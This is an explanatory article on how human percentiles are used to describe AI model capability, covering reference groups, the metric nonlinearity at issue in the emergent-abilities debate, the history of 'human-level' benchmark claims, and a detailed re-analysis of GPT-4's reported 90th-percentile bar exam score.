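# Human percentiles as a measure of AI capability: their use in lab announcements, the press and policy

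## What does a percentile say about a model?

A human percentile is the percentage of people in a stated group who score below a given score. Schools, universities and licensing bodies have long reported exam results this way, and since 2023 the companies that build large language models (programs that learn to predict and produce text) have done the same for their models. A company gives its model an exam written for people, marks the answers, and looks up where that mark would fall among human candidates. In the best-known case, OpenAI said in March 2023 that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of takers on a simulated version of the bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers. Similar figures now come from programming contests, mathematics olympiads and tests for specialists.

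Before AI existed, psychometricians, who study the statistics of testing, had worked out most of what a reader needs to judge a percentile. They did this for human candidates, though, and the usual interpretation of a high rank also depends on a fact about people that may not hold for models.

### From mark to rank

An exam's raw score is usually the number of correct answers. Raw scores from different sittings are hard to compare because one paper may be harder than another. Examiners therefore adjust the scores statistically for difficulty, a process listed under "equating" in the *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* from the US testing company ETS, and convert them to a scaled score on a fixed range. If the July paper was slightly harder than the February one, 126 correct answers in July and 130 in February might both become a scaled score of 560.

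The percentile is calculated last, by counting how many people in some group scored lower. The rule for counting tied scores varies. The *Assessment Glossary* of NCME, the US professional body for educational measurement, counts only the scores below the candidate's. ETS's most common method adds half of the ties. *SAT Nationally Representative and User Percentiles*, from College Board, which runs the main US university admission test, adds all of them. The choice hardly matters on a scale with hundreds of possible scores. But on an exam with five grades, where 15% of candidates earn the top one, a top grade sits at the 85th, 92nd or 100th percentile depending on the rule.

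The comparison group matters far more. Suppose an exam's scaled scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 100. A model that scores 560 is 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. It scores higher than about 73% of all takers, which puts it at the 73rd percentile of that group.

The same 560 would have a different percentile among people retaking the exam after failing it. If their mean is 440, with the same spread, the score is 1.2 standard deviations above that mean, which is the 88th percentile. The model could also be ranked only against those who passed, with the pass mark at 500. Half of all takers passed, and about 23% of all takers scored between 500 and 560, so the model is at about the 45th percentile of those who passed.

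The model was the same for all of these figures. A company could truthfully announce "better than 88% of test takers" without saying which test takers. A percentile is incomplete without its reference group, the people against whom the score is ranked. According to ETS, two percentiles can be compared only if they refer to the same group of people on the same test.

A percentile depends on the reference group, and the SAT has two official ones. A total score of 1360 is at the 95th percentile of all US students in the 11th and 12th grades and at the 90th percentile of students who took the test, so "top 5%" and "top 10%" are both correct. The gap varies by score. A score of 750 is at the 8th percentile nationally and the 11th among test takers, so no fixed correction converts one percentile into the other.

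Professional exams seldom have national percentiles, since only people seeking to enter the profession take them, as would-be lawyers take a bar exam. NCME calls percentiles based on a test's own takers "user norms". They describe whoever took the test in some period, and those people may not represent any well-defined population.

### Uneven steps

A percentile gives a model's rank among human test takers, whose scores cluster near the middle. Suppose that on the invented exam, each of a developer's successive models scores exactly 100 scaled points higher than the last.

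| Scaled score | Percentile of all takers | Gain in percentile points |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2 | |
| 400 | 16 | 14 |
| 500 | 50 | 34 |
| 600 | 84 | 34 |
| 700 | 98 | 14 |
| 800 | 99.9 | 2 |

The rise from 400 to 600 adds 68 percentile points, while the equal rise from 600 to 800 adds 16. Someone who saw only the middle column would conclude that progress was rapid and then stalled. ETS warns about the same distortion in human results, where moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile nearly always reflects a larger difference in performance than moving from the 45th to the 55th. On the invented exam, those differences are 36 and 25 scaled points.

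A well-known dispute in AI research concerns the same kind of distortion. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described tasks on which small models score no better than chance and larger ones suddenly do well. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the researcher's choice of metric can create this jump. In their main example, arithmetic, suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability *p*, and an answer earns credit only if all *L* digits are right. If digits are roughly independent, which they concede is an approximation, the chance of credit is *p* to the power *L*. For a five-digit answer, as *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

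They then checked this against real outputs. On multiplication and addition tasks, scores across four models of the GPT-3 family jumped sharply under all-or-nothing marking but improved steadily when marked by how far each answer was from the correct string. On larger test sets, the small models also scored above chance, which the original tests had been too short to detect. In a collection of claimed leaps on BIG-Bench, a large set of language-model tasks, more than 92% appeared under two metrics, both of which give full credit or none.

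Converting a score to a percentile is a nonlinear transformation, steep in the middle and flat at the ends, so it can make steady improvement look like a leap or hide a real one. Schaeffer and colleagues' reasoning about nonlinear metrics therefore applies to percentiles, though they did not write about them.

The replies mostly concern whether *all* leaps are artefacts, which Schaeffer and colleagues never claimed. Wei, a co-author of the 2022 work, objected in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that all-or-nothing marking often reflects what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 is of little use. Wei added that nobody had yet used the smooth measures to predict when the jump would arrive. *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), a post on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, makes a similar point with an analogy. An athlete's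 jump height grows gradually with training while the chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply, and many real tasks require clearing a whole row of hurdles.

The 2022 paper had already checked three text-generation tasks with partial-credit metrics, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues weakened this evidence by showing that two of those metrics are themselves sharply nonlinear. Later experiments provide stronger evidence. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and tracked them on multiple-choice exams. Accuracy stayed at 25%, the level expected from guessing, until the models' general prediction error fell below a certain level, and then it climbed. The probability that the models gave to the correct option followed the same pattern. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025),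 in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models from hundreds of random starting points and found that the runs split into a cluster that learned the task and a cluster that did not, even under a continuous measure of error. The chance of learning the task rose gradually with model size. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concluded that the metric explains some reported leaps but not others.

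A large jump in percentile is not by itself evidence of a large jump in ability, but readers can usually tell from the scaled scores whether there was one. Wei's defence also works better for a pass mark than for a rank, because a correct sum or a law licence is useful in itself, whereas a model is not competing with the other candidates for a place.

### Rank against people, score against a standard

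In testing, a norm-referenced score, such as a percentile, gives a candidate's position relative to other candidates. A criterion-referenced score compares the candidate with a fixed standard, such as a pass mark or the completion of a task. On the invented exam, if next year's candidates are stronger and their mean rises to 560, a model that scores 560 again still passes but drops from the 73rd percentile to the 50th.

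Fixed standards have drawbacks too. Somebody has to choose the pass mark, and a candidate close to it may pass or fail by luck. Standards in different fields also have no common unit. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) give the example of memory measured by how many two-digit numbers a person can hold and metacognition measured by levels in a rubric. Human percentiles seem to solve this problem by putting everything on a scale from 0 to 100, which is probably a good part of their appeal.

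Contest ratings, such as those on the programming site Codeforces, appear alongside exam percentiles as another way to compare models with people. A rating is estimated from a contestant's results against rated opponents or problems, and it rises when the contestant does better than expected for that rating. People who publish a model's rating often convert it to a percentile of the site's users, which makes those users the reference group.

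A human baseline is the score of a sample of people on the same test as the model, and an expert baseline samples specialists in the subject. Researchers need a baseline when people don't already take the test. Romero and colleagues complain that the samples are often whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students, collaborators or paid online workers, so "human level" may refer to quite different groups of people on different tests.

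### What the exam measures

All of this assumes that the exam measures the ability it is taken to measure. The degree to which a test does so is its construct validity. A test can fall short by leaving out important parts of the ability or by letting something irrelevant affect the score. AI testing has been lax about this, and *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites an audit of 445 benchmarks (standard test sets for models) in which only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity.

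AI researchers worry more about contamination than about any other irrelevant influence on a score. Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data. A model trained on the questions or answers is like a candidate who saw the exam in advance, except that the developer may not know it happened. The percentile is misleading even when the marking is perfect, because the reference group took the exam without that help.

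### Why a person's rank supports more guesses

Employers and universities care about exam ranks because people who rank high on an exam tend to do well at other things too. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reviews later evidence that these correlations are positive almost everywhere, that a single statistical factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in scores, and that this factor also predicts school and job performance.

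A person's percentile on one exam can help predict their performance on a test they haven't taken. Suppose that the correlation between the invented exam and some other test is 0.5 among people, and that scores on both follow a bell curve. A person at the 90th percentile of the exam is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. The best guess for their score on the other test is half that, 0.64 standard deviations above the mean, which is about the 74th percentile. Without the exam result, the best guess would be the 50th. People make this kind of inference without noticing it, and experimenters have since measured the habit in people's judgements of AI.

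Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In a July 2026 snapshot of a public leaderboard, Zhu found that every pair of its twelve benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79 across the 96 model configurations that had a full set of scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor analysis in which a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation across ten benchmarks and 156 models. Both figures are higher than the corresponding ones for humans.

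A correlation between two tests across models shows that models that do better on one tend to do better on the other, but it doesn't show where any model stands among people. For example, four models could score at the 20th, 50th, 80th and 95th human percentiles on a law exam and at the 1st, 2nd, 4th and 8th on a test of planning a week's deliveries. The models rank in the same order on both tests, but the best one is near the top of the human range in law and near the bottom in planning.

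The correlations also partly reflect when the models were released. People are a natural population, while models, as Krakauer points out, are a series of products, each built to beat the last, with overlapping training data and developers who optimise for known benchmarks. Newer models do better than older ones across benchmarks, which is enough to make the scores correlate. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor, and removing the date trend cuts that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5% to about 60%. A general factor therefore remains, but it is weaker than the raw correlations suggest.

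Krakauer also reports that the main factor's share on four benchmarks fell from 92% in 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering arrived. The later figure rests on four models, and one factor still dominates in Zhu's larger and newer sample, so the decline is only tentative evidence that the pattern has weakened.

Romero and colleagues placed several abilities on scales anchored to the world's population and found that models' knowledge ranks above their other abilities. Most professional exams reward knowledge heavily, so an exam rank would overstate a model's other abilities. *HUME* (2025) compared people and models on 19 text tasks and found a correlation of 0.52 between their scores, so how hard a task is for people only moderately predicts how hard it is for models. Predicting the 74th percentile on one test from the 90th on another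 relied on a coefficient measured among people, and nobody has provided an equivalent for a model at the same rank.

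## How did human rank become a headline for new models?

AI researchers compared their programs with people long before they quoted percentiles. The older claim was "human-level" performance, meaning that a program's score had reached the human baseline on some test. In one of the best-known cases, that baseline came from a single trained annotator, and in another it came from a pool of hurried crowdworkers.

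### Who stood behind "human-level"

The ImageNet challenge was an annual contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each photograph, and it made an error if none of them was correct. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), Russakovsky and colleagues gave the same task to two people. The first practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 test images and got 5.1% wrong. The second practised on 100, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong, and nearly half of those errors came from overlooking the correct category in the list. GoogLeNet, the winning program that year, got 6.8% wrong on the first person's images and 5.8% wrong on the second's, so it did worse than the first person and much better than the second.

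Later comparisons used the 5.1% figure. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), by a Microsoft team, reported an error rate of 4.94%, and its subtitle begins "Surpassing Human-Level Performance". A rate of 5.1% measured on 1,500 images has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so a lead of 0.16 points could easily be chance, even if one person could represent everyone. The team warned in the body of the paper, but not in the title, that the result did not mean machines recognise objects better than people in general.

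SQuAD, a reading test from Stanford, has more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers $9 an hour and suggested a pace of five questions in two minutes. They collected at least three answers to each test question, treated the second as the human answer and marked it against the others. The human answers matched exactly 77.0% of the time. Most mismatches were over which words to include, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", so the score largely measured how often people selected the same words.

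In January 2018 programs from Alibaba and Microsoft scored 82.44 and 82.650 on a revised version of the SQuAD reading test, against 82.304 for people. Fortune ran a Bloomberg report on the result under the headline *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018). Alibaba's corporate news site, Alizila, covered it in *Alibaba AI Model Tops Humans in Reading Comprehension*, along with the customer-service work the company had in mind for the technology. Full Fact rejected the claim in *Are computers getting better than humans at reading?* (2018), quoting the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, who explained that SQuAD's makers had tested people to check the quality of the questions, not to measure how well people read.

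*Know What You Don't Know* (2018), which introduced a harder version of SQuAD, conceded that the first version had probably underestimated human performance. It measured people by a majority vote over an average of 4.8 answers per question instead of a single answer. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) reports that programs later beat that baseline too, by 4.1 points. The 2018 headline was therefore premature about crowdworkers, but it was right about where the scores were going.

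Declerck and colleagues found similar problems in SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. The best programs had overtaken people on six of them. For most tasks, the human baseline came from 100 questions, as little as 3% of the test, while the programs answered every question. Where researchers disclosed the human participants' pay, it ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. By contrast, IBM's programs played against human champions at chess and on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

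### Exams come with their own crowd

Researchers who use a professional exam to compare a model with humans don't need to recruit test-takers, because thousands of people already sit the exam under supervision every year. Most of them have studied for months because their careers depend on it. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, academics began giving exams of this kind to it and closely related models.

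Bommarito and Katz (2022), in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, ran GPT-3.5 on a full practice paper of the bar exam's multiple-choice section. It got 50.3% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and reached a passing rate in evidence and torts. Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, found that ChatGPT scored at or near the pass mark on all three parts of the US medical licensing exam. Semafor soon had a running list of such results, *Here are all the academic exams ChatGPT has passed (and failed)*, which included passing grades in four law courses at the University of Minnesota and a B to B- on a Wharton business school final.

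Nearly all of these results were measured against a standard, as a pass, a fail or a letter grade. The Minnesota professors added that ChatGPT would do worse than their average student, but nobody was basing an announcement on rank.

### The GPT-4 launch

OpenAI made human rank a headline result for GPT-4 when it launched the model on 14 March 2023. In the first paragraph of the launch page, it reported that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. In the sentence before, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 was "less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios".

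OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the full results in a table of 34 rows. The table covers the Uniform Bar Exam (UBE), the admission tests for US law schools, universities and graduate schools (LSAT, SAT and GRE), and fifteen Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high-school students take for university credit. It also includes science olympiad papers, two school mathematics contests (AMC 10 and AMC 12), a medical self-assessment, sommelier theory papers and programming problems. OpenAI gave percentiles for 26 of the rows, and they range from the top of the scale to the bottom.

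| Exam | GPT-4 score | GPT-4 percentile | GPT-3.5 percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology olympiad semifinal | 87 / 150 | 99–100 | 31–33 |
| GRE Verbal | 169 / 170 | about 99 | about 63 |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 / 400 | about 90 | about 10 |
| LSAT | 163 | about 88 | about 40 |
| AP Biology | 5 / 5 | 85–100 | 62–85 |
| GRE Quantitative | 163 / 170 | about 80 | about 25 |
| GRE Writing | 4 / 6 | about 54 | about 54 |
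| AP Calculus BC | 4 / 5 | 43–59 | 0–7 |
| AP English Literature | 2 / 5 | 8–22 | 8–22 |
| AMC 10 | 30 / 150 | 6–12 | 10–19 |
| Codeforces | rating 392 | below 5 | below 5 |

GPT-4 was at or above the 80th percentile on 16 of the 26 and below the 50th on six, using the lower end of each range. It scored 30 points on the AMC 10, slightly less than GPT-3.5. A candidate who guessed every answer would also expect 30 points, because the contest has 25 questions with five options each and gives six points for a right answer.

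OpenAI described its method in an appendix. It used recent official exams where they were public and bought practice exams for 2022–2023 where they were not. For most multiple-choice tests, staff refined their procedure on one exam and then ran a held-out exam once. The prompt contained worked answers to similar questions, and the model wrote an explanation before choosing a letter. The model answered each essay or free-response question once. One or two paid graders with relevant experience marked the essays, and OpenAI marked the other written answers against official rubrics. Some questions had appeared in the training data, so OpenAI also scored each exam without them and reported the lower score.

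To convert marks into exam scores, OpenAI used an SAT chart from a test-preparation site and AP calculators from a study site. It then looked up each score's percentile in the most recent distribution it could find for that exam's takers. The 2022 distributions for the two AMC contests were not out yet, so it used two from November 2021 and reported the widest percentile range they allowed. For Codeforces, which has no exam paper, it simulated entering ten recent contests.

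The AP rows show how much these percentiles depend on the reference group. A grade of 4 out of 5 put GPT-4 at the 71st to 88th percentile in Chemistry but only the 43rd to 59th in Calculus BC, because about 41% of those who take Calculus BC earn the top grade.

The "GPT-4" results in the table also come from more than one version of the model. A version dated 1 March 2023 answered the multiple-choice questions, an unfinished version from 23 February answered the written ones, and a version from December 2022 took the biology olympiad. A single exam score could therefore combine answers from two versions, whereas a human candidate answers the whole exam. OpenAI judged that other small inconsistencies in its method mattered little, and this one may not have mattered much either.

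### Why the bar exam?

GPT-4 ranked higher on some other exams than on the bar exam. It reached about the 99th percentile on both GRE Verbal and the biology olympiad, and the 93rd on the reading half of the SAT. But its gain over the previous model was largest on the bar exam, at 80 percentile points. The next largest gain was 68 points on the biology olympiad, measured between the lower ends of the ranges. OpenAI used percentiles from only these two exams to illustrate the model's advantage over ChatGPT on its GPT-4 product page.

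An editor choosing one exam result for the public would probably have picked the bar exam anyway. It admits people to a well-known profession, and half of the marks are for writing, which had seemed beyond a machine's ability. The improvement could also be summed up in five words, "bottom 10% to top 10%". OpenAI could not have reported a similar improvement on GRE Writing or AP English Literature, where the two models got identical scores.

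Casetext, a company that sold AI tools to lawyers, and CodeX, a centre at Stanford, ran GPT-4's bar exam for OpenAI, and the researchers' institutions publicised the result. Illinois Tech, the university of the law professor Daniel Martin Katz, issued the press release *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), dated the day after the launch. It put the model in the 90th percentile and described it as performing complex legal tasks "on par with or better than humans". Bucerius Law School, Katz's German affiliate, published almost the same text as *OpenAI and Bucerius Center Collaborate on GPT-4 Evaluation Paper*, but put the model in the top 15%. Neither release named the group of test takers or a source for the rank. OpenAI's appendix gives no source either, which later led to the re-analysis *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*.

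Launch-day coverage followed OpenAI's emphasis. Fortune (2023) reported the bar exam figure and the high LSAT and SAT percentiles. A day later, Semafor's *Here's how GPT-4 scored on the GRE, LSAT, AP English* covered more of the exams and noted that the model had done poorly on the writing tests. OpenAI had published the low scores in the same table as the high ones, but it put the bar exam in its first paragraph.

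### From percentiles to PhDs

A model at the 90th percentile can gain at most ten more points, however much it improves, which is probably one reason why OpenAI's later comparisons used more select groups of people. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It placed o1 at the 89th percentile of users on Codeforces problems and among the top 500 US school students on a qualifying exam for the mathematics olympiad. It also reported that o1 exceeded "PhD-level accuracy" on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, in a comparison with scientists it had recruited.

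Unlike a percentile, "PhD-level" does not refer to a position in a distribution of scores. A doctorate certifies that someone has completed original research on a narrow subject over several years, and no exam ranks the people who hold one. OpenAI's figure meant that o1 had answered a larger share of the GPQA questions correctly than the recruited PhD holders had. OpenAI said in its announcement that the result did not imply o1 was more capable than a PhD in all respects, only that it was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve.

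Executives dropped the qualification when they spoke more freely. In June 2024 Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, compared GPT-3 to a toddler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, and expected PhD-level intelligence "for specific tasks" within a couple of years. At the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, the chief executive, Sam Altman, likened GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert in any topic, where Murati had mentioned only specific tasks. Their descriptions of GPT-3 were more than ten years of schooling apart. Neither comparison came from a test, so the two accounts give no way to tell which was right.

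The IQ score is the most literal version of human rank. Test publishers set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so each score corresponds to a percentile, and 120 is about the 91st. The journalist Maxim Lott, of the site Tracking AI, gives models Mensa Norway's online test, and in September 2024 o1 scored about 120. It did worse on questions that had never been online, which suggests that some of its score came from familiarity with the published test. As with exam ranks, nobody has shown how well a model's IQ predicts its other abilities.

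Altman used the scale in early 2025, when he said that models seemed to gain about one standard deviation of IQ a year. He called this a "vibe" and not scientifically accurate. At that rate, models that started at the human average would outscore 84% of people after one year, 98% after two and 99.9% after three, leaving almost no room on the scale for further gains.

By then OpenAI was relying less on exam ranks in its written launch material. Its GPT-5 page led with the share of problems solved, such as 94.6% on the 2025 mathematics qualifier and 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5 did as well as or better than experts in roughly half of cases in an internal test of work from more than 40 occupations. Comparing finished work is a better guide to usefulness than an exam rank, though the result depends on who the experts were and who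 judged the work. Comparisons with PhDs had moved into executives' remarks on stage.

### What a rank does for the company that announces it

The best defence of human ranks is that most people cannot interpret raw benchmark scores. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI also gave a score of 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. A reader unfamiliar with MMLU cannot tell how good that score is or whether the remaining 13.6% matters, but knows roughly what a bar exam is and what it means to beat nine candidates in ten. A human rank also fits in a headline and puts successive models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on a common scale.

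Percentiles can make progress look larger, however. Between those two models, the MMLU score rose from 70.0% to 86.4%, or about 16 points. The bar exam score rose from 213 to 298 out of 400, which is 21% of the scale and 80 percentile points. The 80-point figure is accurate, because a great many candidates score between 213 and 298, but it is also the one a marketing department would most likely choose.

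Lay readers could also have been given a statement without a ranking. Illinois Tech's press release gave the highest pass mark in the country, Arizona's 273, and a score for GPT-4 of 297 (OpenAI's table has 298). "GPT-4 would pass the bar exam in every state that uses it, and GPT-3.5 would fail in all of them" is as familiar as "top 10%" and nearly as short. It needs no reference group, and it conveys the size of the change. "Top 10%" is presumably attractive because, unlike the pass/fail statement, it tells readers that the model beat most humans. The defence therefore justifies translating benchmark scores into something people understand, but it doesn't show that this has to be a rank.

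The companies that announce these results sell the models, and their customers must choose among products whose quality is hard to judge. In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) asked how much published benchmark scores help with such choices. In September 2024 they interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used or decided against using benchmarks in their work, including academics, policy analysts, industry researchers and product staff.

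The interviewees were comfortable using benchmarks to compare one model with another, which supports part of the case for a common scale. Academics generally accepted the scores as a measure of research progress. People in product and policy work often found them inadequate for real decisions because the benchmark task was too different from the one they had in mind, and some had built internal tests instead. A low score could stop a team from deploying a model, but a high one did not guarantee deployment.

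The interviews cannot show how common these views are, because they covered only nineteen people, recruited through professional networks, social media and one another's recommendations. They were also about benchmarks in general, and an interviewee who distrusted MMLU might have trusted the bar exam more. But the complaint that benchmarks are far from real use applies at least as strongly to an exam written for people. Unlike most people who saw "top 10%" in March 2023, the interviewees could run their own tests before relying on a model.

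## Did GPT-4 score in the 90th percentile on the bar exam?

GPT-4 scored near the 90th percentile of people who took the Illinois bar exam in February, when most candidates have already failed at least once. Among people taking the exam for the first time, its score is at about the 62nd percentile, and among those who passed, about the 45th. These lower figures are estimates from Eric Martínez's *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (preprint May 2023, journal publication 2024). Some of the assumptions behind them are doubtful, but correcting those changes the percentiles by only a few points.

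### How GPT-4 took the exam

The Uniform Bar Exam (UBE) lasts 12 hours over two days. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions (the MBE), 120 from six essays (the MEE), and 80 from two longer exercises (the MPT), in which candidates use a supplied file of documents to do a lawyer's task, such as writing a memo. A score of 270 is enough to pass in nearly every state that uses the exam.

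Daniel Martin Katz, Michael Bommarito, Shang Gao and Pablo Arredondo ran the exam for OpenAI. They posted a draft in March 2023 and published the final version, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, in a journal in April 2024. For the MBE, they bought a full-length practice exam made up of official past questions. They used two prompts, one of which asked the model to justify its answers, and three settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. They ran each combination three times, for 18 runs in total. GPT-4 got 75.7% right on average, compared with 49.2% for ChatGPT and about 68% for human candidates. It beat the human average in five of the seven subjects and fell short in torts and constitutional law. Its largest lead was in the subject of evidence (85.2% against 65%). OpenAI searched its training data for the questions and found none.

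The written questions came from the July 2022 exam. Katz and colleagues gave GPT-4 one sub-question at a time, because it had written fuller answers that way in early trials, and lightly reworded each essay sub-question into a complete sentence. Human candidates don't get this help. Two of the researchers, a law professor and a licensed attorney, compared the answers with "representative good answers" that state examiners publish, and agreed on marks out of six. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 on both the essays and the longer exercises, while ChatGPT averaged 3.0 and 2.8. GPT-4's best essay, on evidence, scored 5.0, and its weakest, on civil procedure, scored 3.5. In its lowest-scoring answers, it miscalculated how to distribute the assets of an invalid trust and misapplied the Rule Against Perpetuities, a property rule that law students also find hard.

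Katz and colleagues added 157 points for the MBE, 84 for the essays and 56 for the exercises, for a total of 297. OpenAI's total is 298 because the company counted the MBE as 158, as does an account of the study on the legal site JD Supra.

The 84 and 56 are exactly 70% of the points available, and 4.2 is 70% of six. In a real sitting, examiners scale written marks to the MBE instead of converting them by simple proportion. Scaling gives both halves about the same average and spread, so a candidate's written points depend on how well everyone else wrote. Simple proportion is probably about right near the pass mark. A mark of four generally counts as a pass, and by proportion it is worth 133 points out of 200, close to the 135 that make up half of a passing total. The points for the extra 0.2 would depend on the other candidates' marks.

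Two of the four authors, Gao and Arredondo, worked for Casetext, which Arredondo had co-founded. Casetext would gain from a high score because its recently launched legal assistant, CoCounsel, ran on GPT-4, as the company confirmed when the model came out (LawNext, 2023). This interest could hardly have affected the score on the MBE, which has an answer key, but the written marks depended on the authors' judgement.

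### The chart behind the 90th percentile

Katz and colleagues focused on GPT-4's total score and how it compared with the pass marks and the average candidate. Their March 2023 draft gave an overall percentile only in a footnote. They wrote that, on a chart "generally available online", GPT-4 would be approaching the 90th percentile and ChatGPT would be below the 10th. OpenAI reported about the 90th and about the 10th. Neither document named the chart.

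The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which writes the UBE, doesn't publish percentiles for it, so the 90th-percentile figure couldn't have come from an official UBE table. The states mostly publish pass rates, since passing is all that matters for a licence. Illinois, however, published percentile charts for its own, similar exam until it adopted the UBE in July 2019, and people preparing for the UBE used them to estimate where they stood.

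On the Illinois chart for February 2019, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile and 290 is at the 85th, so 298 is at about the 89th. This fits the footnote's wording, and Reuters later identified that chart as the benchmark Katz and colleagues used.

February candidates are weaker than July candidates because many of them are retaking the exam after failing. In Illinois, 426 of the 710 candidates (60%) in February 2021 were repeaters. In February 2023, 62% of first-time candidates there passed, compared with 35% of repeaters. The overall pass rate was 43%, compared with 68% in July. On the Illinois charts, the median score was about 264 in February 2019, a failing score in most states, and about 282 in July 2018.

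OpenAI wrote that its chart of exam results plotted the lower end of each percentile range "to be conservative". But of the two Illinois sittings of the bar exam, it used the one that gave GPT-4 the higher percentile.

### The same score against other groups

Martínez first replaced the February chart with the latest July chart that Illinois had published, from 2018. On that chart, 290 is at the 59th percentile and 300 at the 70th, so interpolating puts GPT-4's 298 at the 68th. This change lowered its score from the 89th percentile to the 68th without any statistical model.

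Repeaters make up about 23% of July candidates nationally, and on the MBE they score 16 points lower than first-timers on average. Martínez wanted to compare GPT-4 with first-timers alone, but nobody publishes a percentile chart for them, so he approximated their scores with a bell curve based on a mean and a standard deviation.

The NCBE gives the mean MBE score of first-time test-takers as 143.8. Because examiners scale the written half to the MBE, Martínez assumed that its mean was also 143.8, which makes the mean total 287.6. He estimated the standard deviation from the pass mark and failure rate in New York, the state with the most candidates. He divided the difference between the pass mark and the mean by the z-score below which a normal distribution has the same share of candidates as failed. The percentiles in his tables imply a standard deviation of about 35.

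GPT-4's score of 298 is 10.4 points, or 0.30 standard deviations, above the mean for first-time test-takers. If their scores follow a bell curve, GPT-4 is at about the 62nd percentile of that group.

To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed every total below 270. That mark is 17.6 points, or 0.50 standard deviations, below the mean, and about 31% of first-timers score below it. About 62% score below GPT-4's 298, so 62 − 31 = 31% of first-timers passed with a lower score than GPT-4. Dividing that by the 69% who passed gives 45%, which puts GPT-4 at the 45th percentile of first-timers who passed.

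He repeated the procedure for each half of the exam, with GPT-4's scores of 158 on the MBE and 140 on the written part.

| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois candidates, February | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
| Illinois candidates, July | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-timers | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-timers who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The whole-exam figure combines a strong multiple-choice result with a written result slightly below the median for first-time test takers. JD Supra reported that GPT-4 had reached the 90th percentile on both halves, but its written score was only at the 69th percentile even on the February chart.

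Martínez gives GPT-4's rank among those who passed as the 45th percentile in the body of the article and the 48th in the abstract. His published method produces the 45th. The 48th may be left over from the preprint, whose abstract gives the 63rd percentile for first-timers and the 48th for those who passed. In an earlier version, Martínez took the standard deviation from the Illinois July chart, which implies roughly 31. With that value, the calculation above gives exactly those percentiles for a score of 298. For the final version he switched to New York's pass rate, and the abstract now gives the 62nd for first-timers but still the 48th for those who passed. The abstract could also have used a rounded score, since his table of percentiles lists the 48th for a score of 300.

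### How much depends on his assumptions?

Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve, and the Illinois data support that assumption. A bell curve with a mean of 282 and a standard deviation of 31 matches the July chart to within about three percentile points at every score listed.

The standard deviation of 35 is less well supported. He combined a national mean with the pass rate of one state, and New York's first-timers may differ from the country's. The figure is also hard to reconcile with his own numbers for the two halves of the exam. Each half has a standard deviation of about 17.6, so the total can have a standard deviation of 35 only if the halves are perfectly correlated, which he accepts they aren't. If the correlation were 0.7, the total would have a standard deviation of about 32, and GPT-4 would be at the 63rd percentile of first-timers and the 47th of those who passed.

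The assumption about the mean matters more. Examiners scale written scores across everyone in a sitting, so first-timers' written mean could differ somewhat from their MBE mean. Reworking his calculation with other values gives these percentiles for a score of 298.

| Assumption changed | First-timers | First-timers who passed |
|---|---|---|
| None (mean 287.6, standard deviation 35, pass mark 270) | 62 | 45 |
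| Standard deviation 30 | 64 | 49 |
| Standard deviation 40 | 60 | 41 |
| Mean 5 points lower | 67 | 48 |
| Mean 5 points higher | 56 | 41 |
| Pass mark 260, as in Minnesota | 62 | 51 |
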